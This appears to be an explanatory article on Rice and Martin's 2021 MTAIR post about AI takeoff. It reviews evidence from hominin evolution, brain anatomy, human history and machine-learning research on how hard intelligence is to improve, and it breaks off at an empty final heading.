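# "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence": a 2021 model of the evidence about AI takeoff

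## What is the post, and what does it try to find out?

*Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence* is a post about how hard it is to make a mind more intelligent. Issa Rice and Sammy Martin published it in August 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected sites that host much of the discussion of risks from advanced AI. People have long disagreed about AI takeoff, the transition from AI just short of human-level ability to AI far beyond it. They tend to cite the same few precedents, such as the evolution of the human brain, the rise of science, and the record of AI research, but often draw opposite lessons from them. Rice and Martin collected these arguments from the literature and arranged them as one part of a larger model, so that readers could see which beliefs lead to which forecasts.

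The post maps a debate without endorsing the claims it lists. It focuses on what it calls cruxes, which are questions that people dispute and whose answers would change what they conclude about AI. In the comments, a reader objected to the claim that the small size of the human genome suggests a simple brain design. Someone replied that the claim was listed as a potential crux and not necessarily endorsed.

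### The project behind it

The post is the second of eight in a sequence from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) describes the project as an attempt to map the key hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk and convert the map into software that can take in probabilities. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn an earlier, informal diagram in 2019, without numbers, of the main disagreements in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The MTAIR team wanted to add more disputes and newer research to that diagram and make it able to perform calculations.

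The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, when the project was still called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" Outside volunteers worked alongside the laboratory's staff and continued afterwards with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Manheim led the project with Aryeh Englander of the laboratory and Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eth's job was to fit the separate parts together.

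### How to read the model

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing decision models and running calculations on them. Each node in the diagram stands for a claim or a quantity, and some nodes, called modules, open into smaller diagrams. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change how probable B looks, whether or not A causes B.

An arrow in the model can represent evidence without representing a cause. For example, an arrow elsewhere in the model runs from the date when human-level AI arrives to the number of breakthroughs still needed to build it. The causation runs the other way, since the missing breakthroughs help determine the date, but anyone confident of an early date should still infer that few breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth use this example in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth post of the sequence, and reassure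 readers that it is fine for the logic to feel backwards. The analogies need this reading more than any other part of the model, because the layout of a primate's brain has no causal effect on AI and can bear on it only as evidence.

The arrows never form a loop, so probabilities can be calculated in order from the starting nodes to the final ones. The team planned to ask experts for those probabilities and then run the diagram many times, each time with values drawn at random from the experts' estimates (a Monte Carlo simulation). This would give a rough probability for, say, a particular kind of catastrophe. Rice and Martin's module is near the start, and its results feed into the modules on when human-level AI will arrive and how takeoff will go.

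### Four terms

The project uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for roughly human-level AI, which it defines as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, either individually or collectively. A large collection of narrow programs would therefore qualify if together they could do almost all of those tasks. The project uses this term instead of "artificial general intelligence" or "transformative AI" because many people think those terms carry assumptions about what intelligence is or what advanced AI will look like.

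A discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump in AI capability, much faster than the earlier trend predicted and not caused by self-improvement. Martin and Eth's likely example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software. A project 99% of the way to a working emulation presumably has far less than 99% of the emulation's abilities, so the last step would bring most of the gain at once.

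An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which HLMI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the better AI speeds up that research further, and progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range. The loop could start as soon as HLMI arrives or after a stretch of slower growth, with or without a discontinuity.

Finally, takeoff speed is how fast world output grows once HLMI has matured as a technology. In everyday argument, people use "fast takeoff" for all of these ideas at once, which is one reason they misunderstand each other.

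### The four outputs

Rice and Martin's module ends in four questions. Put so that a "yes" always counts against a fast takeoff, they are:

1. Are further improvements in intelligence difficult at around the level of HLMI?
2. Beyond HLMI, does the difficulty grow exponentially or faster?
3. Is there a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level?
4. Does something external, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run, limit progress more than the intelligence already available does?

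The authors are inconsistent about the direction of two outputs. They introduce the third as whether a ceiling lies near the human level, but later list it as the ceiling being far above HLMI. The fourth, which they label "previous intelligence is a bottleneck", is more confusing. In the takeoff part of the model, a "yes" under that label is a condition for an intelligence explosion, but in one passage they list the same label among the possible reasons to doubt that an explosion could happen.

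The post calls an improvement difficult if it takes a lot of research effort or many separate insights. The threshold for the second question is exponential growth in difficulty, because that is roughly what would cancel the gains from AI doing AI research. If each step takes twice the effort of the one before, the tenth takes 512 times as much as the first, and the AIs doing the research would have to double their output with every step just to keep the pace steady. If difficulty grows more slowly, the same doubling of output makes each step arrive sooner than the last.

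A ceiling on intelligence could be physical, but Rice and Martin think it more likely that there would be one in effect, because there is no common scale of intelligence on which a machine could stand far above a person. François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, argues that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that human minds are highly specialised for human bodies and surroundings. Rice and Martin count agreement with Chollet as a "yes" to the ceiling. This classification is slightly strained, because a machine might outdo people at each of ten thousand separate tasks without there being a single scale to rank them on, and the practical consequences would be much the same as if there were one and the machine ranked far higher.

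Chollet also makes the standard argument for an external limit. Speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not raise output if the rest of the line can't keep up, and Chollet thinks a better brain without a richer environment is similarly limited. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, makes a milder version of the argument. Progress in computer chips depends on building factories and securing materials as well as on chip design, so there is no single task called "doing science" for an AI to accelerate. The limit could also be computational rather than physical. In the post's example, emulated brains run a million times faster than ours. Ordinary computers would seem a million times slower to them, so the emulations would spend much of their time waiting.

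### Why difficulty became the central question

Two of the four outputs concern how difficult it is to improve intelligence, at HLMI and beyond. Rice and Martin reached them by working backwards from a disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, treats human evolution as a case of massive gains in ability under roughly constant selection for intelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, denies this. Yudkowsky expects takeoff to be discontinuous and probably concentrated in one place, while Christiano expects it to be continuous and probably spread out. Facts about human evolution imply nothing about AI without a further belief connecting the two, which Rice and Martin describe as implicit on both sides. They decided to treat it as a belief about how difficult improvements in intelligence are.

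Christiano and Robin Hanson have both made statements that support this reading. Christiano has called it implausible that progress will consist of a few key insights falling into place, which amounts to saying that improvements near HLMI are difficult. Hanson, an economist who debated takeoff at length with Yudkowsky, came close to naming the crux when he suspected that everything came down to how powerful architectural insights in AI are and how quickly people can find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough".

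The summary of these positions in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* helps show why the post has two questions about difficulty rather than one. By Martin and Eth's account, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether there will be a discontinuity around HLMI. Christiano expects the economy to complete doublings of about a year each on the way up, while Yudkowsky expects no significant doublings. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about difficulty near the human level. Hanson expects no intelligence explosion, though he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months. A dispute with him is more about how difficulty changes further above the human level.

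Still, the connecting belief is an inference, and other beliefs could explain the same link. Christiano questions whether selection for intelligence was constant. Someone could share that doubt and conclude that evolution is uninformative without having an opinion about how hard minds are to improve. Some people may also settle on a view of takeoff first and then interpret the fossil evidence to fit it. The model doesn't distinguish these cases because its arrows show only which beliefs go together.

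### Five places to look for evidence

Nobody could observe how hard it is to improve HLMI, so the post draws on five areas that might resemble it: human evolution, the human brain, human culture and history, the history of AI, and machine learning. Each is an example of intelligence or of its development. The post also covers "general priors", which are broad beliefs about the nature of intelligence that a person holds before looking at any analogy, such as whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea.

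The model includes two questions about every claim from these areas. Take the claim that the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has the same basic structure throughout. The first question is whether this is true, which neuroscientists can investigate. The second is how much more likely it would be if intelligence were easy to improve than if it were hard. Rice and Martin think people often have far better grounds for answering the first question than the second, so they keep the two separate to avoid mistaking confidence about brains for confidence about AI.

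### Reception and later history

The post drew 27 points and 11 comments on the Alignment Forum. That is a small response, although no other post in the sequence got more comments and four of the eight got none. One reader expected the project to turn into "a sort of wiki-like thing" where newcomers could learn about AI risk and find their own position in the debate. Most of the other comments were technical, and some came from the team. Manheim considered feedback on the sequence "a critical secondary goal" and a form of expert consultation, and eleven comments provide little of it.

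The sequence's last post dealt with elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgement. The team had decided it was too early to ask for probabilities, because experts might not mean the same thing by the same words. They instead used pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. A participant sorts cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explains the groupings aloud, while an interviewer asks why certain cards belong together. At that point the team had tried this only internally and had not worked out how to summarise the results. They also said the map might prove more valuable than any numbers put into it. In a comment under another post in the sequence, Englander wrote that the team had built a dashboard where users could enter their own estimates, but had not yet got to much of the quantitative work or to the formal elicitation.

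In June 2022, seven members of the team, including Rice and Martin, summarized the material in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Its abstract describes an initial implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates". An undated case study by Lumina, the company that makes the Analytica software, describes the quantifying work as part of a second phase that was then under way. According to the case study, *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, Englander collaborated with two Lumina executives in that phase.

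*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later post from the project, puts numbers on a different argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. It turns that case into an Analytica model, using probabilities from reviewers whom the funder Open Philanthropy had already asked to assess Carlsmith's report. Their median estimates imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. Users can also give weight to broad "outside view" considerations, but the five analogy areas are not inputs. The project does not seem to have published probabilities or results from outside experts for Rice and Martin's module itself.

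Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to automate the kind of work MTAIR did. The system extracts the structure of a written argument, then attaches probabilities to it. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists structured expert interviews among the ways MTAIR gathered its estimates, which is hard to reconcile with what the team wrote about its own progress. The chapter is more useful on why MTAIR stalled. Meyer estimates that formalising each argument took 200 to 400 expert-hours, and notes that the finished models went out of date quickly and were awkward to use without the right software.

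Meyer again used Carlsmith's argument as the test case. The analogies would be a harder test because AMTAIR represents the links in an argument as causes and effects. That suits a chain of events leading to a catastrophe, but it leaves no obvious place for a fact about the neocortex, which is relevant only as evidence about AI.

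## What do human evolution and the brain say about how hard intelligence is to improve?

Evolution has produced only one species that does science, and Rice and Martin draw two kinds of evidence from that species. The history of human evolution bears on how much work each gain in intelligence took. The brain bears on how complicated the resulting design is and whether people are already near the best it allows.

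### The case from hominin evolution

The evolutionary argument comes mainly from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which Yudkowsky looks at how much intelligence natural selection produced for the effort it took. If each step up in intelligence among hominins (the species more closely related to people than to chimpanzees) had been far harder than the one before, the later steps should have taken far longer. In Yudkowsky's figures, *Homo erectus* came about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, but *Homo sapiens* came only 1.8 million years after *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concedes that named fossils are not evenly spaced steps in ability, so the argument also relies on brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat. Together these seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

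Another argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominin brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting overall. When announcing the paper, Yudkowsky warned against reading this growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

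Yudkowsky finds no sign of diminishing returns, but he says in a footnote that nobody can strongly conclude that returns increased, because selection for intelligence almost certainly rose as well. Rice and Martin overstate this when they summarize his paper as having demonstrated accelerating returns. His weaker claim is still useful to the model, because steady returns would be evidence against exponentially growing difficulty.

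### Dividing by selection pressure

The post splits the argument into the claims that selection for intelligence was not hugely stronger in hominins than in earlier primates, and that the growth of intelligence accelerated on the way to *Homo sapiens*. To see why the strength of selection matters, suppose an early primate lineage gained 10 points of intelligence in a million years, and a hominin lineage later gained 30 in the same time. If selection for intelligence was equally strong in both, the same amount of selection produced three times the gain in hominins. If selection was six times as strong in hominins, each unit of selection produced only half the gain it had before, so intelligence had become harder to improve even though it was rising faster.

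Yudkowsky expects that selection for intelligence intensified, perhaps by a lot, because a contest between two humans is more likely to depend on intelligence than a contest between two scorpions. "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence" argues that even so, the returns to improving intelligence are unlikely to have fallen steeply. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. With a tenth of the advantage, the chance drops to 0.6% and the time rises to about 190,000 years. If improvements had become much weaker than that, most would never have spread.

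This argument sets a minimum for the *fitness* gained from each mutation. The intelligence gained could still have shrunk if small advantages in intelligence brought ever larger fitness rewards. Yudkowsky allows for this in one case, runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. But any arms race to outwit rivals could have had the same effect, and Yudkowsky thinks hominins increasingly competed on cognition, so the argument is weaker than it looks.

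Later evidence supports the claim about acceleration, at least for brain size. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues analysed about seven million years of hominin fossils and found that brains grew relative to bodies mainly through gradual change within species, and that this growth was faster in more recent lineages. They did not measure how strongly selection favoured intelligence, which is hard to do from fossils. Rice and Martin suggest that acceleration would count as evidence even if selection for intelligence had been weak before hominins, but that is true only if selection then stayed roughly constant among hominins.

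Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has poisons far better than all the rest. But humans did have close rivals until fairly recently. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues identified a skull from Harbin, China, as Denisovan, another extinct human group. Its braincase holds about 1,420 millilitres, well within the modern range. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is so wide partly because the groups in between died out.

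### Was evolution selecting for the right thing?

Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not steadily optimising for what makes humans powerful. Chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Those abilities benefit groups of humans far more than individuals, but natural selection acts mostly on individuals. Selection can also begin to favour a trait quite suddenly when circumstances change, and the trait may then improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

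In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't explain the main fact, which is that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also build a nuclear plant. He argued that natural selection had time to make only a modest number of genetic changes, so there must be places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Those places exist whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers might stumble on one too.

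The case made in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a LessWrong post on Christiano's argument, depends partly on whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. The author gives this only a 30% chance, and points to the years in which the field neglected neural networks. In the comments, the author proposes a thought experiment about whether monkeys bred for their progress towards a technological civilisation would improve more smoothly than our ancestors did. Christiano would presumably expect so, while the author leans slightly towards thinking they would not.

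One commenter there defends Christiano with the example of a physics student who turns to abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. The student's skill at algebra jumps suddenly, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else before.

This debate fits awkwardly into a model built around difficulty. Christiano says it would be unsurprising if *simple* changes to chimpanzees made them much better at science or technology. If so, some improvements just below the human level are easy, the opposite of the view Rice and Martin attribute to him. The real disagreement is about whether developers will find the easy improvements early and in small pieces, or late and all at once. Readers of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* were confused about the same point. One thought the absence of simple changes supported a fast takeoff, while another thought their presence did.

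A rival explanation attributes human success more to culture than to brains. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* starts from the fact that what other animals learn is lost when each generation dies.

Rice and Martin add a caveat: language came very late in human evolution but early in the development of AI. This is a bigger problem for the analogy than their brief mention suggests. Yudkowsky links evolution to engineering by imagining that researchers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. The paper argues that it would then be astonishing if they needed another 90 years to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered that last stretch comparatively quickly. But AI development has not passed through a *Homo erectus* stage. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero were less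 deeply general than a chimpanzee, but that GPT-3 was better than a chimpanzee at a wide variety of text problems and MuZero at a wide variety of Atari games. No hominin had that mix of abilities, so it is hard to say which part of the evolutionary timetable should apply to such systems.

### How much design fits in a genome?

On the brain, Rice and Martin begin with an argument Yudkowsky made in the debate with Hanson. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording even one bit about each would take over 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome therefore cannot specify every connection, and has to work more like a set of rules for growing a brain that then learns.

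The reader who objected to this argument accepted that the genome sets a limit, but said that the limit "can be quite high" because the environment supplies much of the information. This is a good objection to calling an adult brain simple, but it weakens the argument about AI less, because developers have to invent the rules but can supply an environment through text, images or simulated worlds.

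According to *A critique of pure learning* (2019), passing information through the "bottleneck of the genome" may select for more generic rules for wiring and learning. Engineers who start a new AI system from a trained one don't face this bottleneck, because they can copy most or all of its connections.

A small genome is weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to *improve*. Short rules can still be very hard to find, because you can't infer from their length how many bad alternatives there are to search through. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animals with brains in which to search. The 750 megabytes are also an upper limit on the design of the whole body, and the part that matters to intelligence could be a tiny share of that or a large and intricate one.

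### One algorithm or many specialised parts?

If the neocortex has the same structure throughout, it may run one basic algorithm that works on any kind of input. Rice and Martin give two pieces of evidence for this. When researchers redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, brain regions usually devoted to hearing were able to process the visual signals. Some blind people also learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, apparently with the help of brain regions that usually handle vision. One piece of evidence against a single algorithm is that the cortex has regions with distinct functions, in much the same places in everyone.

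Nerves from the eyes normally reach the same part of the cortex in every person, so even a perfectly uniform cortex would develop a visual region in the same place each time. The consistent layout of the cortex across people is therefore only mild evidence against its regions sharing a common algorithm.

The evidence that the cortex runs a single algorithm has weakened too. In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed well-known cases in which part of the cortex seems to take on a new function, and argued that they mostly show the brain strengthening abilities and connections it already had. If so, a blind person's visual cortex may always have had some capacity to process spatial information from sound. The cortex is therefore adaptable within limits, but the idea of a single algorithm remains unproven.

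### Do more neurons mean more intelligence?

A simple algorithm would matter most if running more of it produced more intelligence. Rice and Martin therefore ask whether the number of neurons in an animal's cortex predicts how intelligent it is. Counts for whole brains seem at first to fit this idea. A honeybee has about a million neurons, a pigeon 310 million, a dog 2.25 billion, a chimpanzee 28 billion and a person 86 billion.

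An African elephant, however, has about 250 billion neurons. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which is best known for coordinating movement, so the elephant has fewer than we do if we count only the cortex. But even cortical counts don't fit the pattern completely, because one estimate gives the long-finned pilot whale about twice as many neurons in the neocortex as a person.

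Brain size is a worse guide to intelligence than neuron count because neuron density varies widely across species. *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), one of the post's sources, gives about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds. A small crow can therefore have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey.

Birds are a useful test because their brains are organised very differently from ours. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, another of the post's sources, argues that if birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons perform about equally well, more than one brain architecture can support intelligence. More speculatively, working designs might then be fairly easy to find, given enough neurons and energy.

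Neuroscience has since strengthened the premise that the two architectures are separate. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that sensory circuits in birds and mammals have similar layouts but develop from different regions of the embryonic brain and at different times, which suggests that they evolved independently. Independent evolution in birds is valuable evidence because it avoids a bias in the human case. People could only have found themselves on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved, but clever crows didn't have to evolve there too. Still, crows are evidence only that evolution can produce crow-level intelligence more than once, and that level is far below HLMI.

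The harder problem is measuring intelligence across species. There is no general IQ test for animals, so AI Impacts had people rate descriptions of bird and primate behaviour without knowing which animals were described, according to *Neurons And Intelligence*. These ratings partly measure how clever a behaviour looks to a human. Researchers also disagree about whether animals have a general intelligence that neuron counts could predict. Responding to an article that had drawn mostly on mammals, Irene Pepperberg (2017) pointed to substantial evidence of general intelligence in crows and parrots in *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g*. Another response held that rigorous tests did not yet support the article's claims.

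### A bigger primate brain, or a new kind?

In the comments on the post, a team member said they should have included as a crux whether the human brain is a scaled-up version of a more generic primate or mammal brain. A reader thought this was probably true of the sensory and emotional parts, but saw language and mathematics as a large leap. The reader said other animals seem unable to handle recursion, such as clauses nested inside clauses, except perhaps to a very shallow depth.

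The anatomical evidence supports the team member's view. Bigger primate brains have proportionally more neurons, which is not true of most mammals, and the human brain has about three times as many as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky agrees that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex, but doubts that size explains much. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms.

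Even if language was a qualitative leap, it need not have been difficult to evolve. One small change in the brain's wiring might have made recursion possible, in which case a major improvement required little evolutionary change. Language would have been hard to evolve only if it needed many new adaptations that had to work together. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives very rough estimates for a related question, why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. It assigns 15% to the skills being too complex for them to evolve, 45% to evolution not directly selecting for the skills, and 40% to the skills not being very useful without other human-level abilities.

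### Are people already near the best design?

Rice and Martin's remaining argument from the brain is that people share the same basic design but differ greatly in intellectual ability. Their example is John von Neumann, a mathematician whom colleagues found almost inhumanly quick. His ability was mostly not due to a larger brain. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann's brain was evidently not even twice the normal size. Brain size and IQ correlate at around 0.3, so size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain part of that link.

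This shows that large gains are possible without a new design, but not that they are easy to achieve. Von Neumann was one of billions of people, each with a different mix of genes and experiences, and nobody knows how to produce another. A search that succeeds so rarely is difficult by the post's own definition. AI developers could copy the result as often as they liked, which would make it easier to have many such minds but not to find the next improvement. Scientific output may also exaggerate differences in underlying ability, since a slightly quicker researcher can reach a discovery first and get all the credit.

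The evidence from drugs is weaker. Stimulants, psychedelics and changes in mood sometimes improve people's thinking, and there are rare reports of people gaining abilities after brain damage. Rice and Martin reason that if the brain were already at a peak, crude interference should almost always make it worse. But evolution tuned the brain for survival and reproduction while keeping its energy use tolerable, and a stimulant that helps someone study may also reduce their sleep or appetite. A brain could be close to the best compromise for a hunter-gatherer and still have room to improve at mathematics. The gains from drugs are also small, so even real ones are little evidence about whether a small change could bring a large gain.

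## What do human history and the record of AI research say?

Human brains have changed little since the last ice age, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. Better brains can't explain that progress, so human history is evidence about how much a species can gain from methods, institutions and accumulated knowledge. AI research is a more direct precedent, and the evidence from it has changed the most since 2021.

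### Science as a single insight

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described science as a "core trick" of human civilisation. On this view, the scientific method was an insight about how to organise and conduct inquiry that suddenly gave people much greater control over nature. If one insight could do that without any change in human brains, an AI might make a similar breakthrough and become far more capable. Rice and Martin therefore list Yudkowsky's claim as a reason to think that improvements in intelligence are easy.

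It is debatable whether science was one insight, since it developed over centuries and also needed printing, better instruments and people with the time and money for research. A bigger question is how many such insights remain. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. Hanson granted that humans had gained something powerful, probably the ability to share culture through language. But he thought an AI in someone's basement would need a series of comparable advances to overtake the world, while Yudkowsky thought "you just need one or two". Hanson also argued that if a group of humans with improved brains were isolated in a forest, ordinary people would still outcompete them by drawing on civilisation's accumulated knowledge.

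In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky takes seriously the worry that some gains happen only once. Speech and writing may have taken humans across a threshold after which knowledge could accumulate, and that gain can't be repeated. One reply is that humans may be only 1% of the way across, since they can't copy skills from one head to another as AIs could. But the first 1% might have been worth more than the other 99%. On the other hand, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if humans had already crossed the main threshold. Yudkowsky leaves the question unresolved.

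The analogy is also weaker for today's AI because a language model learns from text that already describes the scientific method and three centuries of its results. It may still discover another powerful method, but it can't benefit from discovering this one.

### Limits on human organisations

People also waste a lot of intelligence when they work together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat "the World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves online. Yudkowsky uses the match to illustrate how badly human problem-solving scales with the number of people. This is partly because researchers have to communicate in slow, imprecise language, which AIs could bypass by copying skills directly.

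Wei Dai, another writer on AI strategy, makes an economic version of the argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Companies often gain from getting bigger, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, so companies eventually stop growing. Dai attributes much of this cost to people wanting different things. For example, managers have to monitor staff, and people withhold information from each other. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy.

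*Train once, deploy many*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds a source of scale economies unrelated to loyalty. A company with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of a model and can also train a better model that does more with the same resources. Its output therefore more than doubles, as long as prices hold steady.

Rice and Martin counter that even early and fairly unintelligent AIs don't have the human problem of communicating between separate minds. Whatever AI gains from avoiding that problem may therefore show up long before HLMI, as part of the ordinary trend. A sudden rise at HLMI would need some advantage that arrives only then.

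### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In chess, for example, programs that searched through huge numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The lesson is bitter because researchers keep building in what they know, which helps for a while but is eventually outperformed by brute-force computation.

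Rice and Martin reason that if Sutton is right, more computing power and data should keep producing smooth gains in search and learning, which should plausibly add up to smooth gains in *general* intelligence. If developers can raise general intelligence just by making systems bigger, they argue, then it is easy to improve.

The last step depends on what counts as easy, because smooth progress can still require huge increases in computing power. If every doubling of computing power cuts a system's error rate by 5%, halving the error rate takes about 13.5 doublings, or nearly 12,000 times the computing power. Halving it again takes another 12,000-fold increase. If computing power counts as effort, this is the exponentially growing difficulty that is an obstacle to an intelligence explosion in the model. But the post measures difficulty by research effort and the number of insights needed,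 so a gain that needs only more chips counts as easy, however many chips it takes.

The lesson also fits Christiano's view of takeoff at least as well as Yudkowsky's. If capability rises smoothly with computing power, there is no particular reason to expect a jump at HLMI.

### Would leaps show up in citations?

Hanson suggested using citations to check whether machine learning advances in leaps. If a few breakthroughs drove the field, a few papers should have a hugely disproportionate share of its citations. If citations are no more concentrated than in other fields, progress probably comes from many small contributions, and improvements are hard. Rice and Martin include the test in their model but give no citation figures.

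The citation test is appealing because anyone can run it, but citations are a poor measure of how much a paper advanced the field. Researchers cite a convenient dataset or software tool thousands of times without considering it a breakthrough. AI companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so those methods can't be cited. Most seriously, the test covers only past work. If the decisive insight has yet to come, the citation record would look ordinary until it arrived.

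### What did it mean that GPT-3 could write an app?

In 2020 people found that GPT-3 could write a small working web app from a short description, although nobody had built special knowledge of apps into it. Yudkowsky remarked on this, and Rice and Martin took the remark as evidence of rapid scaling. In their reading, such a relatively unstructured model could do this only if machine-learning systems become more capable and general very quickly with more computing power or minor algorithmic improvements.

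One commenter thought they had missed the point. The commenter read Yudkowsky as continuing an old argument with Hanson about what an intelligent program would look like. Hanson had expected it to contain a vast amount of accumulated content, built up by many projects trading parts and ideas. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". Yudkowsky expected fairly simple code that one team could write and that would then *learn* many skills, and GPT-3 seemed to be an example.

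"Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence" agrees that this was Yudkowsky's immediate claim and extends its argument to include it. It argues that if HLMI also starts as a simple system that picks up abilities as it takes in data, rather than as a collection of specialised modules, it will be easy to improve. (The possibility that minds are made of such modules is also one reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence.) The extension makes sense, but it adds an assumption. A short program can still need enormous amounts of data and computing power for each new skill, so simple code alone does not imply rapid scaling.

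Yudkowsky was right about the code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes today's AI similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says developers use various techniques, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data.

Hanson has a better case on the importance of human content. A commenter who scored the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* agreed with Yudkowsky that developers mostly retrain systems from scratch instead of trading parts, but agreed with Hanson that human content matters, since the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts.

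Experiments also provide some evidence that content matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that what a system learns from can matter more than how it is built, even if developers no longer have to write the content by hand.

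### One big breakthrough?

Another comment on the post objected to the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" because it merges two questions. The first is whether one big insight, or a handful rather than 10,000, can take AI to HLMI and beyond. The second is whether that insight has already happened.

Someone who answers yes to both will think that today's systems are easy to improve, mainly by making them bigger. Someone who thinks the insight is still missing will think that making them bigger won't be enough. But both could expect a fast takeoff. If the insight is missing, AI might improve slowly for years, then quickly once someone finds it and applies it with the computing power and data that have built up in the meantime.

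This is a problem for the model. The second person would deny that machine learning shows easy improvements. In the model, that denial would count as evidence that improvements are hard at HLMI, and so would lower the chance of the fast takeoff this person expects.

A member of the team mostly agreed, and said that later posts covered the possibility of a few key breakthroughs. The team had avoided building the claim around breakthroughs because some people instead expect a "missing gear", meaning a minor change, such as adjusting a training setting, that produces a massive jump. The commenter then asked the team to specify whether "machine learning" meant today's algorithms, the ones in use at HLMI, or all of them. The distinction would have let the second person say that today's methods are hard to improve but the methods behind HLMI will not be.

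### What has happened since 2021

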